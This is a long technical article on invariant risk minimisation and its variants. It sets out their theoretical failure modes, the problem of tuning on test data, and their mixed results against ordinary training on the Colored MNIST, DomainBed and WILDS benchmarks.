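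The digit's shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training and testing. Colour does so 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs, except for the last row, which is a theoretical limit.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
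| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

A model that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% at test, so the ERM model evidently relied mostly on colour. IRM closed about nine-tenths of the gap in test accuracy between ERM and the colour-blind model without any instruction to ignore colour, but its training accuracy was 16.6 percentage points lower than ERM's.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, with labels of +1 and −1. When the bits disagree, the ERM solution follows the colour, though with less confidence than when they agree. The invariant solution always follows the shape, predicting +0.5 or −0.5. After the correlation between colour and label reverses, ERM's loss is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the invariant solution and 0.5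 for always predicting zero. The fixed-classifier version of IRM also finds the invariant solution here, although Theorem 9 does not cover the problem, because flipping a label does not add independent noise to it.

The IRM network was not perfectly invariant. Its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between the training and test environments, compared with 0.5 for the colour-blind model. The same score also corresponded to somewhat different probabilities in different environments, especially at extreme scores, where Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few examples to detect the difference. Still, the remaining dependence on colour seems to have been weak. In an experiment in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network trained with IRM was right only 50% of the time, with low confidence, when colour was the only information it had.

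The task also does not distinguish IRM from some of its rivals. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a method which matches the distribution of the features given the label could in principle do as well as IRM, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment. Such a method would fail if the mix changed.

### Tuning on the test environment

A more serious weakness of the 66.9% figure is how the researchers chose the hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure, which include λ and the learning rate. According to *Fishr* (2021), they came from a random search over 50 trials. The winning combination had a λ of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 iterations.

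Arjovsky and colleagues do not explain which data they used to select the best settings in the experiment. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports that they used data from the test environment, and calls this a limitation of all current approaches to the task. *Gradient Starvation* also acknowledges that the task assumes access to the test environment for tuning every method it compares. The result therefore shows that some settings of IRM make a network largely ignore colour, but not that a user could find those settings without data from the test environment.

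Data from the training environments would have led to a different choice, because colour helps predict the label there and a search for the highest validation accuracy favours settings that let the network use it. The information-bottleneck paper tried 25 settings for each of its methods, and the methods worked on this task only when the validation data came from the test environment. Holding out a whole training environment would be fairer, but Colored MNIST has only two training environments, and IRM needs at least two to make a comparison.

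*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) also selected its models using validation data from the test distribution. *DivIL* (2025) reused the original IRM settings for several methods, including the λ of 91,257. Good scores on Colored MNIST are therefore weak evidence that a method would cope with an unknown shift.

### What the main variants change

Risk extrapolation (REx) replaces the shared classifier with a simpler requirement, that the loss be the same in every training environment. Its most common form, V-REx, minimises

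Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β·Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ),

where the second term is the variance of the losses across the m environments. This suits Colored MNIST, because a classifier based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both training environments, while one based on colour is wrong 20% of the time in one and 10% in the other.

V-REx does not suit the three-variable example, where the label is noisier in one environment. The causal predictor has errors of 10 and 20, with a variance of 25, while the pooled regression has errors of 0.92 and 0.96, with a variance of about 0.0004. The pooled regression would therefore score better on both terms of the V-REx objective, whatever the value of β. Equal losses indicate invariance only if the environments are equally hard to predict. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* also tests IRMX, which adds the V-REx penalty to that of IRMv1.

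IRM games keep the original definition of invariance but solve the two-level problem differently. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model's prediction is the average of their outputs. The classifiers take turns reducing the loss in their own environments while the others stay fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, no classifier can reduce its environment's loss by changing alone, so the average is optimal in every environment. This equivalence between equilibrium and invariance also holds for nonlinear classifiers, so IRM games avoid IRMv1's restriction to rescaling. However, the result applies only at an equilibrium, which training still has to reach.

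Several representations can satisfy the invariance condition on the training data, and some may contain spurious features that do no harm there. Information-bottleneck IRM therefore favours representations that carry less information. In practice, it adds a penalty on feature variance to the IRMv1 objective. The user then has to choose another weight, and the tuning problem on Colored MNIST remains.

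*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) proposes a more recent variant that changes both the form of the penalty and the way its weight is set. It builds on an interpretation of the IRMv1 penalty as a total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. IRMv1 corresponds to a version that averages the squared gradients, whereas the newer penalty averages their absolute sizes and then squares the result. If two environments have gradients of 0 and 2, the average squared gradient is 2, but the newer penalty is 1, the same as for gradients of 1 and 1. A single badly fitting environment therefore counts for less than under IRMv1.

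Wang and colleagues also make λ, the penalty's weight, a function with its own trainable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to increase the penalty while it adjusts the representation to reduce the total objective. Wang and colleagues report that the method beats the same penalty with a fixed weight in most of their experiments. The user must still decide how λ can vary and how fast it can grow. The paper's convergence theorem offers limited reassurance because it uses steps that shrink so quickly that their total length is finite. Training would therefore settle somewhere whether or not the resulting model was invariant.

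## When does invariant risk minimisation miss the invariant predictor?

IRM assumes that only stable features allow a single classifier to be the best in every training environment. It can miss the invariant predictor for four reasons. There may be too few environments to reveal which features are spurious. A predictor can satisfy the gradient penalty in IRMv1 without meeting the full definition of invariance. A nonlinear network can behave invariantly on the training data but not elsewhere. And a large network can fit a finite dataset so closely that the penalty has almost no effect. Collecting more environments solves the first problem but not always the others.

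### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a simple classification model in which the label y is +1 or −1. The invariant features have mean y·μ_c, with the same μ_c and the same noise in every environment. The spurious features have mean y·μₑ, and both μₑ and the variance of their noise can differ between environments. All the noise is Gaussian. The learner is given only a mixture of the features, from which all of them can be recovered, and unlimited data from each environment. Its target is the optimal invariant predictor, which makes the best possible use of the invariant features and ignores the spurious ones.

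Suppose the mixture is linear and there are E training environments and d spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases:

- If E > d, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and gives a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features, so IRM finds the optimal invariant predictor.
- If E ≤ d, some linear representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM therefore prefers it.

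An example with two spurious features, A and B, shows how the second case arises. Each has independent noise with variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. The table gives the means for the positive class; those for the negative class have the opposite sign.

| Feature | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
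| A + B | 3 | 3 | −3 |

If a feature has means ±m and variance s², the best classifier multiplies it by 2m/s² to get the log-odds of a positive label. For A alone this weight is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so IRM would reject A, and B for the same reason. But A + B has means ±3 and variance 2 in both environments, so its weight is 3 in both and it passes the test for invariance.

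Suppose the data also include one invariant feature with means ±1 and variance 1. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 84% of the time in every environment. A classifier that also uses A + B satisfies the IRM constraint and is right 99% of the time in both training environments, but only 7% of the time in the new environment.

A predictor can score well in training without the invariant feature, because A + B alone is right 98% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that when E ≤ d and the spurious features correlate strongly enough with the label, a predictor that uses only those features can satisfy the constraint and do better in training than the optimal invariant predictor.

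A third environment with means (2, 2) would expose the problem, because A + B would have a mean of 4 there, but one with means (1.5, 1.5) would not, because the mean would again be 3. In general, a weighted sum of spurious features looks invariant if the ratio of its mean to its noise variance is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation for the weights to satisfy. With d weights, there is a nonzero solution for up to d environments, but adding one more usually leaves only the solution where every weight is zero.

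This requirement is slightly weaker than the one in Theorem 9 of the original IRM paper, but Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that fewer environments are not enough. Their result holds for any set of linearly independent means, so it is not a rare worst case. A photograph may have hundreds of spurious features, but researchers often have data from only a few hospitals or countries.

Fewer environments can be enough if they differ in more restricted ways. Kamath and colleagues considered inputs and labels with finitely many values, in environments whose distributions depend on a few underlying parameters. If this dependence is analytic, meaning that its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere, almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that meets the full definition of invariance. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways,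 so an accidental match like A + B is very unlikely. If the dependence is merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments can be misleading, because the distributions may start to change differently outside the range those environments cover.

### A penalty weaker than the definition

IRMv1 can miss the invariant predictor even with enough environments, because it checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues found that this check is too weak in a very simple case, their two-bit version of Colored MNIST.

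In this case the shape bit differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit differs from it at a rate β, which is 20% in the first training environment and 25% in the second, so shape is the better predictor in both. In the test environment β is 90%, so the correlation between colour and label reverses.

Consider predictors that output a when both bits are +1, and b when shape is +1 but colour is −1, with the signs reversed when shape is −1. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

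a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so if the equation holds at two values of β, it holds at all of them. It has four solutions. Two of them, a = b = 0 and a = b = 0.8, ignore colour. The other two depend on colour and satisfy a + b = 1.25, with a and b equal to 0.956 and 0.294 in either order.

The third solution, a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, is not invariant under the full definition, because when shape is +1 and colour is −1, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. The predictor is slightly too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in the gradient in every environment, so the penalty is zero.

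The table gives the losses for ordinary training (ERM), the full version of IRM, and IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight λ. The loss is half the squared error.

| Method | a (bits agree) | b (bits disagree) | Loss at β = 20% | Loss at β = 25% | Loss at β = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

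IRMv1 selects the third solution because it has the lowest training loss of the four. This solution depends on colour more than ERM's does, and its loss after the reversal is higher. Raising λ makes things worse because it moves the solution steadily from ERM's towards this one. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Adding environments with a β below 28% would not help either. IRMv1 would select the invariant solution only if the average β across the training environments were between about 29% and 71%.

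All three predictors choose labels according to the shape bit, so all three are right 90% of the time in the test environment. They differ only in their confidence, which matters for a risk score but not for a yes-or-no decision with the threshold at zero.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these rates. IRMv1 lost the advantage over ERM that it had at the original rates, but it did not do worse than ERM, as the algebra predicts it would. When they chose the settings by the training objective, both methods did about as badly as always predicting zero. IRMv1 failed more clearly in a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

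### Nonlinear representations

For nonlinear models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a more pessimistic result: a predictor can almost satisfy the IRMv1 objective and match the optimal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, yet act like ERM in most environments that differ enough from the training ones.

The construction places a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the values that occur there. When an input's spurious features fall inside a ball, the representation keeps only the invariant features. Outside the balls, it keeps all the features, and the model makes the same predictions as ERM.

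If the noise has variance 1 and each ball has radius √(εd), for some ε above 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, p is less than four in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of p, so it is practically zero in high dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that even telling this predictor from the invariant one would take exponentially many examples.

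For the theorem to apply, the new environment's class means must lie at least (√ε + δ)√d from the centre of every ball, for some positive δ. With 100 features and ε = 2, the balls have a radius of 14.1. Suppose there are three training environments, and so six balls, and the new means are 17.1 from the nearest centre. A test input can then land in a given ball only if its noise exceeds three standard deviations towards that ball, so fewer than 1% of inputs land in any of them. The theorem's own bound is looser than this direct calculation. A distance of 17.1 corresponds to a shift of 1.7 standard deviations in every feature. This is a substantial shift, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that it is not unusual, because randomly chosen means in d dimensions also tend to lie at distances proportional to √d. If the new environment reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the predictor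 is wrong on close to 97.5% of inputs, or more.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that such a predictor exists by constructing it, but they did not show that training would find it. Other methods share IRM's weakness, since no objective computed from training data can do much to constrain how a flexible model behaves where there is almost no data. They show that the same construction defeats several alternatives, including REx, which penalises the variance of losses.

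Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a related failure that does occur in training. The invariance condition compares environments only at feature values they share. If a network maps inputs from different environments to entirely different features, there is nothing to compare. In the extreme case, the network only identifies the environment and predicts its average label, which makes the IRMv1 penalty exactly zero.

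To encourage this, they built a dataset in which 90% of the labels are positive in one training environment and 10% in the other. Knowing the environment is therefore enough to predict the label correctly 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the digit's shape. The digit's colour is correlated with the environment, and the researchers can adjust how strongly. Once colour predicted the label better than shape did, IRM's accuracy in the test environment dropped sharply. The original Colored MNIST does not have this problem because its two training environments are so similar that it is hard to tell from colour which one an image came from.

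The mechanism is plausible wherever hospitals have very different rates of a disease and leave recognisable marks on their images, though the dataset is an exaggerated case. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, cite models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays that relied on the source of the image instead of the state of the lungs. Guo and colleagues propose adding a second penalty that makes the features of each class overlap across environments, and report a large improvement on their dataset.

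### When IRM does minimise the worst-case risk

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude from their nonlinear result that IRM can fail if the training environments do not cover the range of possible environments, and that ERM should work just as well if they do. The second claim is too broad if "cover" means only that every combination of features appears in training. In Colored MNIST, each digit appears in both colours in both training environments, yet ERM still relies on colour because the proportions make colour predictive of the label. Ahuja and colleagues proved for a class of linear and polynomial models that ERM remains biased even with unlimited data when some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. IRM can get close to the right solution in these cases. When only the distribution of the inputs changes and the label depends on them in the same way everywhere, both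 methods approach the same solution and neither has a clear advantage.

The most general positive result comes from Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They divide the inputs into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and consider every possible environment in which the label has a given distribution conditional on X₁. In regression, the exact two-level version of IRM minimises the worst-case risk over all these environments under four conditions:

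1. Any continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. Between them, the training environments cover all values of X₁.
3. The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
4. The probability density of the label given X₁ is continuous.

For classification, Toyota and Fukumizu replace the last condition with a requirement that X₁ never determine the label with certainty. The third condition is easy to meet, since the user chooses the size of the representation, and the fourth is mild. The theorem depends most on the first condition, which rules out coincidences like A + B. They say that nobody has yet worked out which training environments would guarantee it in a setting this general. They also assume that X₁ is a fixed part of the input, which suits a table of patient data better than an image. The theorem concerns the exact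 optimisation problem, so it gives no guarantee for IRMv1.

The proof also depends on considering every environment compatible with the stable relationship. With a narrower family there can be several invariant predictors, and IRM may choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, each of which predicts the label stably on its own, though their combination does not. The loss from using the first feature is 0.47 in every environment. The loss from using the second is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3, because the second feature is more often zero, and so less informative, when θ is high. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second feature, even though the first has the lower worst-case loss across the whole family.

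Ordinary causal models can also have several invariant solutions. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that adding variables to the label's causal parents keeps the set invariant as long as none of the added variables is an effect of the label. The parents are therefore the smallest of several invariant sets, and identifying even this smallest set requires two separate conditions on the environments.

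Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, give a different kind of sufficient condition. A model that is optimal in every training environment is also optimal in all others if the training data cover every combination of causal and spurious factors. They assume that the input determines the label's distribution and that data are unlimited. Nobody can verify this coverage with only a few environments. They also point out that a model can generalise only if its representation keeps all the information about the stable causes, and that methods designed to enforce invariance may discard some of it. *DivIL* calls this problem "over-invariance", in which a crude penalty suppresses weaker invariant features as if they were spurious.

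The requirements are milder if environments are sampled at random. Dwork (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, asks how many sampled environments a learner needs to perform reasonably well across a whole family of them. The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, which measures the complexity of the models and environments. Every class of models that is learnable in the standard setting is also learnable in this one. These results give no guarantee if the next hospital comes from outside the family or was chosen because it is unusual.

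### Finite data and excess capacity

The failures so far can occur even with unlimited data. Finite samples add another problem, because random variation leaves almost no predictor exactly invariant in the data. Kamath and colleagues slightly changed the rates in three two-bit environments where IRM finds the right answer, for example from 25% and 10% to 24.5% and 10.5%. With an unlimited penalty weight, the method then learned to predict zero for everything. A fixed λ tolerates some noise. Sampling noise shrinks as the amount of data grows, so λ should increase, but there is no established rule for how fast.

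To handle this, Ahuja and colleagues allowed the penalty to be as large as a small tolerance ε. For the linear and polynomial models they studied, IRM then comes within a distance proportional to √ε of the desired solution, with the number of examples proportional to 1/ε². Under these bounds, halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The guarantee also requires on the order of nᵖ environments, where n is the number of inputs and p is the degree of the polynomial. With 10 inputs and a quadratic relationship, that is on the order of 100 environments.

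Large networks have the opposite problem, because they can satisfy the penalty too easily. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that this is the main reason for IRM's poor results with deep models, and show that IRM reduces to ERM when the model overfits. If a network has memorised every training label, rescaling its predictions cannot improve them in any environment, whichever features it used.

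Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, made the relationship precise. If the total training loss is at most δ, then in every training environment

‖∇Rᵉ‖² ≤ 2Lδ,

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change as we rescale the predictions. The reason is that a loss cannot be negative. If it were both very small and very steep, a short step downhill would take it below zero. Unlike the constructions for nonlinear predictors, this bound holds for any model that fits the training data well, including one that relies entirely on spurious features.

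The limit that the training loss places on the penalty matters most when the fit is nearly perfect. With labels of ±1, squared error and accurate predictions, L is about 2, so a training loss of 0.01 allows a squared gradient of up to 0.04. A penalty of 0.04 would still dominate the objective with a λ of about 91,000, as on Colored MNIST. But a network that keeps memorising the training data can drive both the loss and the penalty towards zero, and then no value of λ makes much difference.

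Arjovsky and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They observed that when some model in the class has zero error, the best invariant predictor has zero error in every environment, so ERM could also find it, given data from many environments. A model that memorises a few environments reaches zero training error without generalising to others.

One remedy is to restrict the network. *RELand* (2023), a paper on estimating landmine risk, notes that other researchers have pruned networks or learned masks to filter out spurious features, but its own system starts with a small model. Yoshida and Slavakis keep the large network and change the penalty, giving extra weight to the environment where it is highest, as a stand-in for more diverse environments. They do this by squaring the gradient for each example before averaging. The new penalty is never smaller than the original, so it is harder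 for the network to avoid, but it is no longer zero for an invariant predictor when the labels are noisy. In the two-bit example, the invariant predictor with outputs of ±0.8 has an average gradient of zero but an average squared gradient of 0.23.

### Diversity and computational cost

Even when the data are enough to identify the invariant features, finding them may take too long. Invariant causal prediction, for example, has to test every subset of the features. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this exhaustive search. They considered a question that looks much easier than finding the causes. Given the exact covariances of the features and the label in two environments, does any set of features have nonzero regression coefficients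 that are the same in both?

Finding the invariant predictor is provably NP-hard, even when the relationships are linear and the invariant solution is identifiable. An efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists generally believe have no efficient solution. Even finding approximate coefficients with a reasonable prediction error is hard.

This is a worst-case result. The proof translates logic puzzles into covariance matrices, and hospital data need not resemble them. Gu and colleagues also propose a method that is efficient under additional conditions. It adds a penalty on each coefficient to the pooled squared error, with larger weights for features that make predictions vary more between environments. Increasing the overall penalty gradually moves the solution from the most accurate one to the causal one. The user also chooses how much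 computation to use in setting the weights, and removing the additional conditions altogether brings back the full computational burden.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, obtained a similar result for finite samples. They constructed problems, with as few as two environments, in which an exhaustive search can find the single invariant direction from a moderate amount of data but no efficient algorithm can. The result rests on the unproven assumption that a certain kind of sparse prediction problem is hard, and Zhou and colleagues stress that it is a worst case. They also list conditions under which efficient methods work, for instance when the correlation between spurious features and the label changes visibly across environments while that of invariant features does not.

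Their other main result concerns the diversity of the environments, which they measure by a number γ, the size of the differences between environments in the spurious features. In a linear model where environments differ only in how the label affects the spurious features, and where these differences extend in every direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k)/(mγ²),

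where d is here the total number of features, k the number of invariant dimensions and m the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data requirement, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. If the environments do not differ at all in this respect, no amount of data is enough.

Simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, were consistent with this. At γ = 0.1, only 20% of the features the method selected were invariant, the share expected from picking at random. At γ = 0.6, all the selected features were invariant.

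The evidence from images is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues compared the accuracy of IRM and ERM in the worst-performing group under low and high diversity of training environments. On Colored MNIST, IRM led by 7 percentage points when the environments did not differ and by 8 when they differed a great deal, so little of its advantage there can come from comparing environments. As diversity increased, its lead fell from 6 points to 1 on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds, where birds appear against misleading backgrounds. In these two datasets, the "high diversity" setting also removed the shared bias between the label and the spurious feature, which makes the task easier for ERM too.

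## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training on image and text data?

The early evidence for IRM came from simulations and from Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed to contain a spurious feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the IRM paper, then ran a broader test of domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several environments and then has to perform well in one that contributed no training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared IRM and seven other methods with ordinary training (ERM) on seven image datasets. None of the eight beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

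### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, DomainBed, includes Colored MNIST and rotated digits. The other five datasets contain more natural images. PACS, for example, shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. They held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest. For every method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 neural networks in all.

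They picked the best of the 20 combinations in three ways, which differed in where the validation data came from. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in the new environment.

| Source of the validation data | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment, held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
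| Test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Most of IRM's one-point deficit in the first row comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. IRM was slightly ahead on two of the other datasets.

ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On PACS, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the previous best method. They suspect the gains came from a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, none of which involves causality. Rival methods, they add, might improve with the same changes. They argue that a new method has to beat a well-tuned baseline, which many earlier papers had not provided. The published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* extends the suite to fourteen algorithms.

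### Choosing the penalty weight

IRM ranked eighth of the nine methods when the validation data came from the training environments, and second when the data came from the test environment. Colored MNIST accounts for the whole improvement. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM even when both used validation data from the test environment.

The ranking is this sensitive because IRM has a penalty weight, λ, that ERM lacks. The user has to choose λ before seeing the new environment, and every way of choosing it requires an assumption about that environment.

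Tuning λ on validation data from the training environments tends to select a value too small to remove a spurious feature that helps prediction in those environments. Holding out a whole training environment can avoid this, but on Colored MNIST it leaves IRM with only one environment to train on during tuning.

Labelled data from the test environment can be used to choose a method's settings, but anyone who had such data could simply train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and they limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test data. They argue that a method is incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

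### Shifts that arise in practice

Some of DomainBed's tasks are unrealistic. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede, anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would start by collecting labelled cartoons. *WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital or a new set of reviewers. These shifts substantially reduce accuracy. On Camelyon17, where the task is to recognise tumours in tissue slides, ERM's accuracy was 93.2% on slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one.

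WILDS tested IRM on nine of its ten datasets, tuning it on validation data from environments used for neither training nor testing. This should suit an invariance method better than validation data from the training environments. The measures differ between datasets, so scores can only be compared within a row. Higher is better throughout.

| Dataset | Task | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animals in photographs from new cameras | 31.0 | 15.1 |
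| Camelyon17 | Tumours in slides from a new hospital | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| RxRx1 | Cell images from new experimental batches | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| MolPCBA | Properties of new types of molecule | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 56.0 | 66.3 |
| FMoW | Land use in later satellite images, worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite images of new countries | 0.45 | 0.43 |
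| Amazon | Ratings by new reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Py150 | Code completion in new repositories | 67.9 | 64.3 |

IRM did worse than ordinary training on eight of the nine datasets. On iWildCam, RxRx1, MolPCBA and Py150, the gap is far larger than the variation between training runs. On the other four, it is less than twice the standard deviation between runs, so those results are closer to a tie.

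CivilComments is the exception, but *WILDS* attributes the gain there to the IRM implementation, which showed the model extra examples from the minority group. Group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst-performing group and is not designed to find invariant features, did better still, at 70.0%.

### Are the benchmarks at fault?

Defenders of invariance methods reply that these benchmarks could not have shown an advantage. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one. If we plot the two accuracies against each other for many models, on axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points lie close to a rising straight line. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, removing a feature that helps in training lowers a model's accuracy in the new environment too.

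A spurious correlation can weaken without becoming harmful. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly 75% of the time everywhere, while the background identifies it correctly 90% of the time in training and 80% of the time in a new country. In the new country, a model that relies on the background is still five points more accurate than the invariant model, which relies on shape. The invariant model is more accurate only if the background's success rate drops below 75%.

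Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still had accuracy on the line, which they take to mean that these datasets are misspecified for testing reliance on spurious features.

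In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Stanford HAI describes the kind of failure it wants benchmarks to capture. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. It could therefore miss patients without a tube, who most needed a diagnosis.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly noted that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, a change of environment alters the images but probably not the relationship between image and label. The theory of Ahuja and colleagues predicts no clear advantage for either method under that kind of shift.

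This explains why IRM might tie with ERM on PACS, but it doesn't show that IRM would win on a better benchmark. Colored MNIST has the reversal that the critics ask for, and IRM still scored 51.8% to ERM's 52.0% without tuning on test data. Misspecification could explain why IRM does no better than ERM, but not why it falls 20 points behind on RxRx1.

A second study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the benchmarks do contain harmful correlations, but averaging over test examples hides them. The researchers trained up to 4,200 varied models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. Their algorithm then searched for the subset of test examples for which accuracy in the training environments was the worst guide to accuracy in the new environment.

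In a chest X-ray dataset, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. In Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 in a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. The X-ray models that performed better overall performed worse for patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

A search through this many images can find patterns by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets using some models and measured the correlations on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the chosen subsets are not just the hardest images. The search nearly failed on PACS, where the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 250 of 3,929 images. The evidence that accurate models rely on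 harmful features is therefore fairly good for X-rays and weak for PACS. These results do not show whether IRM would remove those features.

Tests of language models have related problems. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked question-answering datasets against shortcuts that researchers had already documented. Some supposedly out-of-distribution datasets revealed these shortcuts less well than an ordinary test on data like the training data, partly because they contained the same shortcuts. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared large language models' results on different out-of-distribution test sets after removing the effect of in-distribution performance. Results on two test sets could agree for one model and conflict for another, so a win on one test set may not carry over to another.

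### A causal method that wins in the worst environment

The clearest wins for a causally motivated method come from tests that reverse a correlation on purpose. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, start from the observation that a representation can pass IRM's test while containing only some of the label's causes. It may then fail when a missing cause shifts. Their method, TCRI, trains two representations side by side:

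1. The first, Φ, should contain all the causes of the label. It feeds a classifier that all environments share, and it has to satisfy an IRM penalty.
2. The second, Ψ, collects whatever else helps in a particular environment. Each environment has its own classifier that uses both Φ and Ψ, so that together they keep all the useful information.
3. A further penalty makes Φ and Ψ independent of each other among examples with the same label in the same environment.
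4. After training, the user discards Ψ.

The third step follows from the assumed causal graph, in which the causes produce the label and the label produces its effects. Once we fix the label, the causes carry no information about the effects. But two causes of the same label generally become dependent when we fix the label, so the penalty also discourages the network from leaving one of the causes in Ψ.

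TCRI has its own rule for choosing settings. The rule picks the trained model whose two representations are closest to independent on validation data from the training environments, regardless of its accuracy. Salaudeen and Koyejo tested TCRI on Colored MNIST and on altered versions of PACS and VLCS, the latter of which is a collection of four photograph datasets. The task in the altered PACS is to distinguish things found in towns, such as houses and guitars, from elephants, giraffes and horses. In one environment, the first group comes from cartoons and the second from paintings. Another environment reverses this, and a third consists of photographs. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy in its worst environment.

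| Dataset | ERM | IRM | TCRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.0 | 10.0 | 53.0 |
| Altered PACS | 31.2 | 30.3 | 62.3 |
| Altered VLCS | 37.9 | 41.3 | 49.6 |

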